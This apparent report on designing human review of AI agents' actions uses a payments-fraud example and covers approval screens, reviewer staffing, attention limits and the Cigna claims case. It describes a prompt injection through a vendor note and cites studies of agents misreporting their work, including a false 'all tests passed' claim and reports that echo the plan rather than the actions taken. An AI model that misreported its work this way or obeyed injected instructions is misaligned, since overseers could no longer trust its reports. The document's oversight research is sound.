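This depends on the 3.6 figure, which the company has to measure. Checking a random 100 of the allowed steps each day would find a harmful one only about every 47 working days, which is far too slow. The company would learn more by running copies of past frauds through the rules and counting how many reach the reviewer.

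### Actions, plans and results

The company must also decide when in a task the reviewer comes in. Approving single actions suits irreversible steps such as payments, because the reviewer can compare the actual account number with the record. It also guards against agents describing their actions inaccurately. In a study of eight people using commercial agents, reported in *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) found that the most common error was a mismatch between the action an agent listed and the one it took. One agent reported choosing 4 July as a travel date when it had clicked 9 July.

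Approving a plan works better when the main risk is that the agent has misunderstood the task, since correcting it before work starts takes almost no effort. Inspecting the finished work suits tasks where mistakes are reversible and success can be measured reliably. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes agents at the self-driving company Nuro that run experiments overnight and leave proposed code changes for engineers in the morning. But seven of the eight people in the study by Zhou and colleagues disliked checking only at the end, because they had to search the whole history for the mistake.

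Zhou and colleagues built a mathematical model of when to pause between those extremes, which they published at CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction. It assumes that an agent works through N steps and that each has some probability of being correct. After an error, everything that follows is wrong too. When the agent pauses, the user confirms the work so far. If it is wrong, the user looks through the steps since the last pause to find the first error and corrects it, and the agent redoes the work from there. If the user last verified step i and the next pause comes after step j, the expected time to finish is

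T(i, j) = c + P·V(j) + Σ F(m)·[D(m) + R(m) + V(m − 1)]

Here c is the time to confirm, P is the chance that every step from i + 1 to j is correct, and V(j) is the expected time from step j onwards with the best choice of later pauses. The sum covers each step m where the first error could occur. F(m) is the chance that it occurs there, D(m) is the time to find it, and R(m) is the time to redo steps m to j. The formula leaves out the time spent correcting the agent because someone must correct every error wherever the pauses go. The program works backwards from the last step, storing the best next pause for each position.

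Whether an extra check saves time depends on how long a step takes to redo. Suppose a task has two steps, each 90% likely to be correct, confirming takes five seconds, and finding an error takes five seconds for each step inspected. If redoing a step takes 20 seconds, checking and correcting the task takes 14.4 seconds on average with one check at the end, and 16.7 seconds with an extra check after the first step. If redoing a step takes a minute, the extra check reduces the average from 27.7 seconds to 25.6.

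Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds when the agents paused for checks where the model placed them, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds they took with a check only at the end. The saving was about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but tasks with late errors took 4.5% longer. Thirty-nine of the 48 people preferred the intermediate checks.

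For the payments company, the model is useful mainly for work such as preparing a batch of invoices. Its calculation includes only time, and it assumes that a user who pauses will notice any error. Six of each participant's seven tasks contained an error, so the participants had good reason to look for one. A company also can't fix a payment to a fraudster by redoing the step. If steps are 99.8% reliable, following the model would mean very few pauses, and the one before the £48,000 transfer could easily be skipped. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the model should also account for money and risk, and suggest studying mandatory checks for high-stakes steps, however reliable the agent appears.

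### Should screening replace most approvals?

When Anthropic made its screening the default, it said the screening had matched or beaten manual review on every measure tested, but still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Five months earlier, it had called the screening "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes infrastructure.

The two positions are compatible if they describe different reviewers. The August study compared the machine with people who clicked through routine prompts, and its result is a good reason to stop sending people such prompts. The advice about live systems assumes a person who examines each change closely. Customers in Vorwerck's article draw a similar line. An engineer at the software company Gusto goes back to checking actions by hand when the agent works on live infrastructure, and Nuro and Garner Health,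 a healthcare technology company, each have an employee who won't let the agent send messages to other people without approval. Anthropic chose these customers, so their examples show a common practice among satisfied users but not how well it works.

Nobody has measured whether people who switch to manual approval for a dangerous task become careful. Anthropic's testers approved clearly dangerous commands, which suggests that high stakes alone don't make people read. But a person who receives a handful of requests about a system they know has a much better chance of catching a dangerous one than a tester on the fiftieth prompt. The evidence supports replacing most approvals with screening. For the few that remain, the case for a person depends on information the machine lacks, such as what a supplier says on the phone. Without such information, a deployer has little reason to expect its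 reviewer to do better than the machine.

### When no person approved the step

If a harmful payment is among the 1,900 and goes through without review, the client can't blame a reviewer for approving it carelessly, and in the UK taskforce's view nobody is vicariously liable for the agent. The client could still sue under its contract or argue that the company itself was careless, for example because it allowed payments to new accounts without a call to confirm them.

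Causation could then be difficult to prove. With no checkpoint, the earlier formula reduces to *g*, the share of harmful payments that a proper checkpoint would have caught, so the client needs *g* to be above 50%. A checkpoint that includes a phone call to the supplier is more likely to reach that level than one that only requires a click.

People still made the decisions that let the payment through, but they made them earlier, when they chose the £25,000 threshold, wrote the allow rule and accepted the screening's error rate. If an employee did this carelessly, a court might hold the company vicariously liable, just as it would for a careless reviewer. The blame could also fall on the wrong person again, such as a junior clerk who clicked "always allow" months earlier without knowing what the rule would cover. The company can reduce that risk by recording who approved each rule, what they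 knew about the harmful steps it might let through, and when somebody last checked it.

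## What the reviewer needs to see

Sorting the payments queue leaves the reviewer with about 100 requests a day. The shorter queue helps only if the reviewer's screen shows the facts that make a request harmful, including some about what the agent did earlier.

### Harm that lies in earlier steps

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* gives the example of a user who tells an agent to check supplier invoices against the company's records and give the external auditor only summary totals. The agent reads a vendor's note containing an attacker's instructions and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

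A reviewer could read the whole request and still approve it, because the agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary. The harm depends on how the agent made the file and on a restriction that the user stated at the start. The researchers call this a cumulative violation. A local violation, such as sending a file to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself.

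The £48,000 transfer is also a cumulative violation. A careful reviewer who compared the account number on the request with the one in the supplier's record would find that they matched, because the agent updated the record before proposing the payment. To notice the fraud, the reviewer has to know that the record changed that morning and what prompted the change.

### An experiment with four approval screens

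The same researchers tested how much the screen matters. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media to review the actions of an agent that handled email and calendars, cloud documents and purchasing. Each volunteer used one of four screens, with 20 people on each, and made 12 decisions, for 960 in total. Six of the 12 requests broke the user's restrictions and six were legitimate.

- **Ordinary prompt:** a short description of the action.
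- **Detailed prompt:** the description plus the exact values the agent would use, such as the file and the recipient.
- **Chronological log:** all of that, plus the user's original instructions and a list of the agent's earlier steps in time order.
- **Ledger:** the same facts as the log, organised around the effect of the pending action. In the auditor example, a statement above the buttons explained that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. Reviewers could open the events behind the statement. The ledger did not label the action a violation.

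| | Ordinary prompt | Detailed prompt | Chronological log | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate requests refused | 8.3% | 10.0% | 12.5% | 14.2% |
| Median decision time | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Workload score | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |
| Comprehension questions answered correctly | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |

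Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 percentage points lower with the log than with the ordinary prompt. Treating every decision as independent gives a rough 95% interval of 10 to 35 points, but the true interval is wider because each person made several decisions.

The evidence that organising the facts helps is much weaker. After the researchers adjusted for differences between people and scenarios, the ledger's unsafe approval rate was 7.9 percentage points below the log's, but the interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The ledger may therefore be no better than the log at preventing unsafe approvals. The ledger was probably about five seconds faster per decision. The researchers describe the study as exploratory because they did not register their analysis in advance.

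The ledger also doubled the decision time compared with the ordinary prompt, raised the workload score by more than half and led people to refuse 17 of 120 legitimate requests instead of 10. If the payments reviewer achieved the same rates on the sorted queue, where 3.6 of 100 daily requests are harmful, replacing the ordinary prompt with the ledger would stop about 280 more harmful payments a year and delay about 1,400 more legitimate ones. Five extra delays for each extra harmful payment stopped seems a good trade if the delay is a phone call and the average loss is £5,000.

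The gain in practice would probably be smaller. Half of the requests in the experiment were harmful, so the volunteers had good reason to be suspicious. People miss more harmful requests when such requests are rare. The volunteers were also not professional reviewers, who might know the suppliers but might also be tired of the queue.

The ledger did not help with violations that depended on a chain of steps. People approved seven of 30 such requests with the log and seven of 30 with the ledger. A payments agent might copy client records into a spreadsheet, turn the spreadsheet into a report and attach the report to an email. A single sentence may be too short to explain all that. The researchers suggest a small diagram of where the file came from, or a step-by-step account, but have not tested either.

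### Displays that raise false confidence

A clearer display can also make people more confident in their mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser and lists its steps as it goes. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

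Participants in the first study found the list of steps long and repetitive, and missed small errors that mattered. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. In six runs it guessed the youth price because it couldn't find it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three reached the right answer.

The second study compared three ways to summarise the agent's work. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised the error 39% of the time with a flowchart of its process, 52% with a text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Part of the difference may come from the tasks, because each type of summary was tested on its own set. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable.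 A payments reviewer could make this mistake with the fraudulent transfer, because reading an email, updating a record and paying an invoice is a normal sequence.

For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the checklist and linked each item to the relevant step. Participants who caught an error took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 seconds with the standard display. Accuracy barely changed, rising from 72.9% to 77.1%, or two more correct answers out of 48. When participants missed an error, their average confidence in the wrong answer was 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6. With only 12 participants, all these differences are uncertain.

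The checklist's green ticks may have caused the extra confidence. The researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's reasoning, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the participant saw a tick beside it, as if somebody had checked.

The ledger experiment did not show the same problem. People's confidence matched their results slightly better with the ledger than with the log, although some of that improvement may reflect their higher accuracy. The ledger gave no verdict and took its facts from system records, which may explain the difference. But every statement the volunteers saw was correct. The researchers acknowledge that a wrong statement delivered confidently could cause the automation bias the ledger is meant to prevent, and they propose testing that next.

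### When explanations help

Many approval screens include the agent's reason for the action, but experimental results are mixed on whether such explanations help. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered factual questions with help from an AI system. Explanations made them more likely to accept both right and wrong answers from the system. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the system gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

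Explanations worked better in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the American law school admission test. People who saw the AI's explanation answered 72.5% correctly, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only its answer. The AI alone scored 60%. Even with the explanation, people corrected fewer than half of the AI's wrong answers.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose a theory that may explain some of this disagreement. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right, so an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to choose the correct exit from a maze. An AI system suggested an exit and was right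 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted, and when the system was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route did not change how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, which were hard to solve unaided, it reduced wrong acceptances, because following a line is much easier than searching the whole maze. A highlighted line reduced them more than a written list of turns did, because it was easier to use. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned more for correct ones.

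Anyone who follows the highlighted route through the maze will reach the wall and see that the explanation is wrong. A reviewer can't detect an error in an agent's explanation for a payment, such as "the supplier confirmed the new account by email", just by reading it closely, and so needs something outside the explanation to check it against.

People do use such evidence when it is easy to reach. In the fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 64% of participants opened both evidence passages for every claim, and only three opened none. Explanations did not increase over-reliance, and participants often used the evidence to recognise persuasive but misleading explanations. But these participants had come to check facts, and a clerk with a queue to clear would probably open fewer passages.

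### Why the agent's own account is not enough

An agent can misreport its work even when no one is attacking it. In the first Magentic-UI study, the agent's list of steps showed three items added to an online food order, but the basket held only two. The participant read the list and believed it.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' final reports with automatic logs of the agents' actions, using real developers' work. In the 5,115 sessions with both records, a report mentioned on average 9.4% of the agent's actions. Much of this omission is unavoidable, since the typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims.

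The false claims are more worrying. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had run none. Another reported creating a proposed code change when it had only inspected existing material. A person compared 99 agent claims with the logs and found support for 36. The researchers drew those 99 from claims that simple text matching could not confirm or rule out, so the result is not an overall error rate. An AI model that judged the same claims accepted 66 of them, so a deployer who plans to have a second model check the agent's summaries should test that model too.

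Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than its work. This is a problem for a reviewer who approved the plan, because the report may look most familiar when the agent has done something else. The comparison covered only the order and type of actions in coding sessions, and does not show that the agents meant to mislead anyone.

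An attacker makes the problem worse. In the payments case, the agent's statement that the supplier had changed banks would repeat the fraudster's email. The reviewer would have no independent evidence, even if the statement came with a detailed explanation.

The ledger avoids this by never using the agent's description of its own work. Separate software records each action as it happens, with the exact values and the effects. It also tracks the sources of every file. If the agent makes a new file z′ from the inputs z₁ to zₖ, the software keeps all of their sources on the new file's list:

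L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

Here L is the list of sources. If the agent renames the invoice file or copies it twice, the raw rows will still be on the file's list. A proper file of totals also comes from the raw rows, so the software must consider how the agent made the file as well as what it used. It then classifies the pending action as allowed, a violation, or, if the records are incomplete, unknown.

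In a test without human reviewers, the software flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It also raised five false alerts on 120 legitimate actions. When it automatically blocked violations and unknowns, one agent carried out a forbidden action in six of 120 attack runs, down from 52. That agent also completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. The tests used scripted scenarios and small language models, so the figures may not hold for a real company. The software also needs complete records. When the researchers removed some, it recognised 51 of 80 cumulative violations instead of 69.

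Many teams may not have those records. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, only 20% of developers logged or audited their agents' actions.

### One payment request, shown badly and well

The researchers who built the ledger derived its design from four principles.

1. **Restate the user's intent.** Quote the original restriction, so that the reviewer doesn't have to remember it.
2. **Show the exact action.** Take the tool, the item and the recipient from system records, and check again if any of them changes after the review.
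3. **State the combined consequence.** Describe in one statement what the action would do, given what has already happened.
4. **Make every claim checkable.** Link each claim to its evidence, and show missing evidence as missing.

Suppose the company had told the agent to pay the invoices due on Friday, but not to pay into a changed bank account until somebody had phoned the supplier. The table applies each principle to the £48,000 request, using an invented supplier.

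| | Poor version | Good version |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Not shown | "Pay invoices due Friday. Phone the supplier before paying a changed account." |
| Action | "Pay Harlow Packaging's invoice" | Bank transfer of £48,000 to the account ending 7715 |
| Consequence | "Account matches supplier record" | "The agent changed this supplier's account today at 10:42. This would be the first payment to the new account." |
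| Evidence | "Supplier confirmed new details" | The email with the sender's full address, the old account ending 2043, and "Calls to supplier: none recorded" |

The poor version is short, and its statement about the matching account is true but is the most misleading line on the screen, because the agent created the match. The good version includes the facts that would make a reviewer suspicious, taken from the mail server, the payment system and the supplier record's history, without calling the payment a fraud.

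If Vasconcelos and colleagues are right about effort, the most useful addition would be the supplier's phone number from before the change. It would make the decisive check easy and stop the reviewer from calling a number in the fraudster's email. The company could also disable the "approve" button until somebody records a call, although that would restrict the reviewer as well as inform them.

Payment law has a precedent for the second principle. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, part of an EU regulation from 2018, requires payment providers to make payers aware of the amount and the recipient when payers confirm a payment. The code that authorises the payment must be specific to both, and changing either invalidates it. A deployer could apply the same rule to approvals of an agent's actions, so that an agent with permission to pay £48,000 to one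 account could not use that permission to pay another. The rule would not have stopped the fraud, though, because the account number never changed after the reviewer saw it.

Batch payments are harder to review. The European Banking Authority's *Dynamic linking for batch transactions* says that someone approving many payments at once should be able to check the list of recipients if they wish, and that the code must be linked to every recipient on it. So if the agent put the £48,000 transfer into a batch of 60 invoices, a reviewer could approve the total without opening the list and never see the new account. The company should take payments to changed accounts out of the batch and show each one separately.

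## Setting reviewer workload and staffing

A clear screen helps reviewers only if they have time to read it. In the experiment with four approval screens, people using the ledger took a median of 33 seconds per decision, without phoning anybody. The payments company wants reviewers to call the supplier before paying into a changed account, so a proper review will take minutes. The company can work out how many reviewers that requires.

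### The staffing formula

Reviewers needed = (reviews per day × minutes per proper review) ÷ (minutes a person can usefully review in a shift)

Suppose a proper review takes five minutes on average, including the phone call, and a person can usefully review for 4.8 hours (288 minutes) of an eight-hour shift. The rest of the shift goes to breaks, meetings and unanswered calls to suppliers. The 100 requests in the sorted queue need 500 minutes of review, and 500/288 is about 1.7, so the company needs two reviewers. If it sent all 2,000 daily steps to people, it would need 35.

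| | 100 requests a day | 2,000 requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| Five minutes each | 2 reviewers | 35 reviewers |
| Half the minutes | 1 reviewer | 18 reviewers |
| Twice the volume | 4 reviewers | 70 reviewers |

Managers will find the minutes allowed per request the easiest figure to change, because halving them in a spreadsheet roughly halves the payroll. The company can defend its figure by running seeded tests at different review times and choosing the shortest one at which the catch rate doesn't drop. The formula can also be used to calculate how much time a given number of reviewers will have per request. For example, one person who handles all 2,000 requests in 288 useful minutes has 8.6 seconds for each.

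In a self-published guide, Nakrani adds a review rate, the share of all items that people check, and counts audits as well as approvals. In his example, a system produces 20,000 outputs a day, and people approve 8% before the system acts and audit 5% afterwards. At five minutes each, those 2,600 reviews need 46 people, including 18 for the audits.

Absences affect small teams most. If one of the payments company's two reviewers is ill, the other has 2.9 minutes per request, so the company should train a third person who normally does other work.

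The formula also explains why some organisations make little attempt to read everything. Anthropic's monitors flag 100,000 transcripts every week. At five minutes each, reading them all would occupy about 350 full-time reviewers, while the 50 that staff read take about four hours. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from OpenAI's voluntary reporting that only 0.001–0.01% of its internal coding agents' sessions were escalated for review.

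### What a queue does to the time per review

The two payments reviewers have 576 useful minutes between them and 500 minutes of work, so they are busy 87% of the time. That looks comfortable, but requests arrive in clumps. The standard model for two people who share a queue assumes random arrivals and reviews that vary widely in length. It gives an average wait of

W = m × ρ² / (1 − ρ²)

where m is the average length of a review and ρ is the share of time that the reviewers are busy. At 100 requests a day, the average wait is about 15 minutes. At 110, it is about 52 minutes. Above 115, the reviewers can't keep up and the queue grows every day. The model assumes that the same load continues indefinitely, so a queue that starts empty each morning would be shorter. A third reviewer would cut the average wait at 100 requests to under two minutes.

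Requests can wait without harm if the company can tolerate late payments. But suppliers press for payment, and a manager may tell reviewers to clear the queue by the end of the day. With 200 requests, two reviewers could do that only by cutting each review to 2.9 minutes, and they would probably skip the phone call first.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L the review time each needs and C the time reviewers have. If the load exceeds C, reviewers must either skip some items or review each one less thoroughly. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who are allotted fewer hours per application when they are promoted. After promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

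Naito also points out that an institution learns only about the errors its reviewers catch. Suppose the payments reviewers receive 3.6 harmful requests a day and stop 75% of them, so they stop 2.7 and miss 0.9. The volume then doubles, the company hires no more reviewers, and the catch rate falls by half. Reviewers still stop 2.7 a day, so the company's fraud report looks the same, but 4.5 now get through and losses are five times as high.

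Hiring may only postpone the problem. If reviewers' capacity is s times the current load, and the load grows at a rate g each year, the load overtakes a fixed capacity after

t = ln(s) / ln(1 + g)

years. The two reviewers' capacity is 1.15 times the load. At 30% annual growth they would be overloaded in about six and a half months, and with a third reviewer it would take about 25 months. Naito therefore prefers to slow the growth of the load, for instance by capping how much enters review.

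His argument concerns institutions that anyone can flood with submissions, such as patent offices and scientific journals. He describes the V × L limit as an uncalibrated hypothesis and excludes places like hospitals, where a fixed staff uses AI on a caseload that the institution controls. The payments company is somewhere between the two, because it decides which steps need approval but not how many suppliers its clients take on or how many false emails arrive.

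*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* turns the limit into an operating rule. The deployer sets a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk and tracks how long requests wait and how many approvals each person gives per hour. When the load exceeds the maximum, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. At the payments company, the system might hold the 116th request until the next morning. The managers who can fix the shortage of reviewers would then notice it because payments were late, whereas hurried approvals would hide it.

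### A software company that doubled its output

The most detailed evidence of what an overloaded organisation does comes from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 for engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests each got merged (accepted into the codebase) within twelve months. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

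By April 2026, output per developer had roughly doubled, and about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written code. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the average reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before the growth | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
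| Reviewed with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

As the number of pull requests tripled, the median reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled, but they still commented on about three pull requests a month, so visible examination barely increased. The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so roughly nine times as many changes had no human review.

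Reviewers did not get faster either. Before the growth, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received a commented review took at least 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered only because more changes skipped this kind of review.

The quality measures changed little. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues consider nearly stable. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

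The lost human comments may not have been preventing many serious errors, or the AI reviewers may have caught the same ones. He and colleagues claim only to have found no sudden drop in quality. Their measures miss outages, faults not yet traced, and code that slowly becomes hard to maintain, and the company may have used AI for its safer changes. The case was also unusually favourable, since the company set no limit on spending for AI tools.

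The result is less reassuring for a payments company. A software team often finds out quickly when something breaks, but a payments company may not learn of a fraudulent transfer until the real supplier asks for its money.

Other evidence suggests that this company was not alone. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter and found that human comments per thousand lines of code had fallen by about half since early 2024. Comments also became rarer on changes with no sign of AI authorship, although some of those probably contained undetected AI-written code. Developers interviewed or surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said that the number, size and poor quality of pull requests, along with pressure to produce, led to fatigue and to shallow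 or skipped reviews.

He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much code people review, and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output. They also recommend deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without human review. The company in their study ended up with a similar division of work, but largely by routing changes around an overloaded review queue.

### How long attention lasts

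The 4.8 useful hours in the staffing formula are an assumption, and research on sustained attention suggests that nobody can work them in one stretch. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched for rare, brief signals. Detection had clearly fallen after the first half hour. A half-hour break, or even a telephone call, reduced or removed the decline, and so did telling people how well they were doing. Urging them to pay closer attention had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research since then.

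Short interruptions can also help people stay attentive. Klein and Feltmate describe an early experiment in which people watched a clock-like display while also responding to flashes of light. Without interruptions, they detected fewer signals and responded more slowly as time passed. A 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced both effects.

Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decline in vigilance one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology and say that its explanation remains a central open question. Watchers may become worse at telling signals from other events, or may start to want more evidence before they report one. Klein and Feltmate stress that they may also just stop looking. The remedy depends on the cause. A break should help a reviewer who has stopped looking, while one who has begun to demand too much evidence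 may need to hear about the frauds they approved. Seeded tests can supply that feedback on the same day.

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* notes that some studies don't find this decline and that it may be clearer in groups than in individuals. Both demanding and undemanding tasks can make it worse. *Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World* adds that the classic detection tasks measure attention less reliably than faster ones, because they collect few responses from each person in a given time.

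A payments reviewer's job also differs from watching a dial, because the reviewer has to act on every request and phone calls to suppliers interrupt the work. This may slow the decline. But Anthropic's testers also acted on every prompt, and those who met the dangerous command late in a session were less likely to catch it. Until the company has its own seeded-test results by time of day, half an hour is a sensible limit for one stretch. The 288 minutes would then make about ten blocks, separated by breaks or other work.

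There is less evidence about rotation. Mitchell and colleagues recommend moving people between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and without it, and splitting long periods of oversight into shifts. They have not tested this on people who supervise agents. At the payments company, a reviewer could spend an hour matching invoices by hand, which would also maintain the knowledge the job needs.

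Mitchell and colleagues would also give reviewers a break based on their results, for instance after they miss a planted error. Another warning sign is a fall in review time while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues add that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data in performance reviews. A reviewer who expects that would have a reason to leave requests open longer without reading them.

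### What a second reader adds

If one reviewer catches a share c of harmful requests, and a second catches a share r of those that the first one missed, together they catch

c + (1 − c) × r

Two reviewers who each catch 75% and make independent mistakes would together catch 94%. In practice their mistakes would overlap, as those of Anthropic's testers and its machine screening did. If the second payments reviewer caught 40% of what the first missed, the pair would catch 85%.

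On the sorted queue, the rise from 75% to 85% would stop about 90 more harmful payments a year, saving £450,000 at an average loss of £5,000 each. Reviewing every request twice takes 1,000 minutes a day, so the company would need four reviewers instead of two. It should pay for the extra two if they cost less than £450,000 a year and no cheaper change would work as well. Reviewing only the payments above a certain amount twice might prevent most of the same losses with much less work.

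The gain from a second reviewer depends on the two working independently. If the second can see that the first has approved a request, they may trust that approval, and the first may check less carefully knowing that someone else will look. The company can hide each reviewer's decision from the other until both have answered. It can also give them different jobs, with one phoning the supplier while the other examines the email and the record's history. Their mistakes should then overlap less than if both looked at the same screen.

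### The limit on cervical smears

Few laws limit how much a person may review in a day. American law does so for cervical smears, which laboratory staff search under a microscope for abnormal cells. Like reviewing an AI agent's actions, this work involves looking for rare problems, and missing abnormal cells can leave a cancer untreated. Congress ordered a limit in 1988, after newspapers reported that overworked screeners had misread smears.

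No screener may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours across all the laboratories where they work. They must spread 100 slides over at least eight hours, an average of at least 4.8 minutes per slide, and part-time screeners have a proportionally lower limit. The regulation bars employers from using the maximum as a performance target. Each laboratory must also set a personal limit for every screener, based on their performance, and reassess it at least every six months.

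Some authorities consider 100 slides a day too many. Wadsworth Center's *Pathology Proposed Revisions* (2026), draft standards from New York State's public health laboratory, would set a limit of 80 gynaecological slides, or six minutes each. According to federal guidance, some people cannot accurately examine 100 in a day.

Semi-automated screening devices have raised the number of slides a person may screen in a day. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* explains that regulators set the 100-slide limit long before these devices existed. When the Food and Drug Administration approved the first one in 2003, it allowed 200 slides a day, including time spent on manual review. A rival device approved about five years later got a limit of 170. Some of these devices let the screener examine only part of a slide. The limit is still 100 for slides that a person must search in full.

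The limit's effect is hard to judge because the 1988 law also required laboratories to recheck some slides and test their screeners' skills, and any later improvement could have come from those changes. In a comment to the committee that advises the US government on laboratory rules, Roberson (2012) called cytology workload "a complex issue" and raised the evidence behind the regulation and its enforcement. The limit does rule out the worst case, in which a laboratory gives a screener several hundred slides and a few seconds for each, but that does not show that it was set at the right number.

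The payments company can copy the rule's structure but set its own number. Its formula gives about 58 requests per reviewer per day (288/5), and it could lower that for a reviewer whose seeded-test results get worse late in the shift. As with the screening devices, it could raise the limit if software took over part of the check, but it should first test whether reviewers still catch the frauds the software misses.

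### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

The American health insurer Cigna is a well-known example of the opposite approach. Its software, PxDx, compares the procedure on a claim with the diagnosis and flags claims where the two do not match its list. A company doctor then signs off the denials. In 2023, ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

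At 1.2 seconds each, the 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. One minute each would have taken 5,000 hours, or about 25 doctors reviewing full-time for the two months. Stephan, who signed foreclosure affidavits for GMAC, had 72 seconds per document, 60 times as long as the doctors spent on each denial.

Cigna replied that the software checks whether doctors have submitted the right codes for common, low-cost procedures, and that it speeds up payment. It also said that the check happens after treatment, so it doesn't deny anyone care. The second point is fair, but the patient may still have to pay the bill.

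The first point raises a harder question about the staffing formula, which is what counts as a proper review. If the decision consists only of comparing two codes with a list, a doctor adds nothing, whether the review takes 1.2 seconds or five minutes. Cigna could then have let the software decide openly and kept its doctors for appeals and unusual cases. But if the law or the policy requires a doctor's judgement, a proper review includes whatever the doctor needs to make that judgement, such as the patient's records, and the company has to staff for that.

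Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they say that Cigna's doctors used the software to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case proceed in March 2025. He dismissed the claims for denied benefits because the plaintiffs had not alleged enough facts, but allowed them to try again. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, he also rejected some claims as too late and agreed with Cigna that three plaintiffs had no standing to complain about PxDx.

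Two named plaintiffs remained by August 2026, when both sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) asking the judge to make 29 October 2026 the deadline for the plaintiffs' request to represent a wider class of patients. Cigna had by then handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the lawyers had questioned several of its witnesses and were sharing those interviews with a second class action over PxDx in Connecticut. The trial is currently scheduled for 30 November 2027, so a ruling on whether 1.2 seconds can count as a review is probably more than a year away, if the case gets that far.

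## Giving reviewers the power to refuse

A reviewer who has time to find a problem can still fail to stop it if refusing is difficult or puts them at a disadvantage. The EU AI Act and California's privacy rules require reviewers to have authority but give little detail about what that authority involves. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide the ability to intervene into the understanding to recognise that something is wrong and the control to do something about it. They warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

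For a payments reviewer, control means being able to refuse without a superior's consent, take time to investigate, delay a payment without penalty, escalate a problem to someone who can fix it, and halt the agent. Reviewers can have very few of these powers in practice even when company policy grants them all.

### How each power fails

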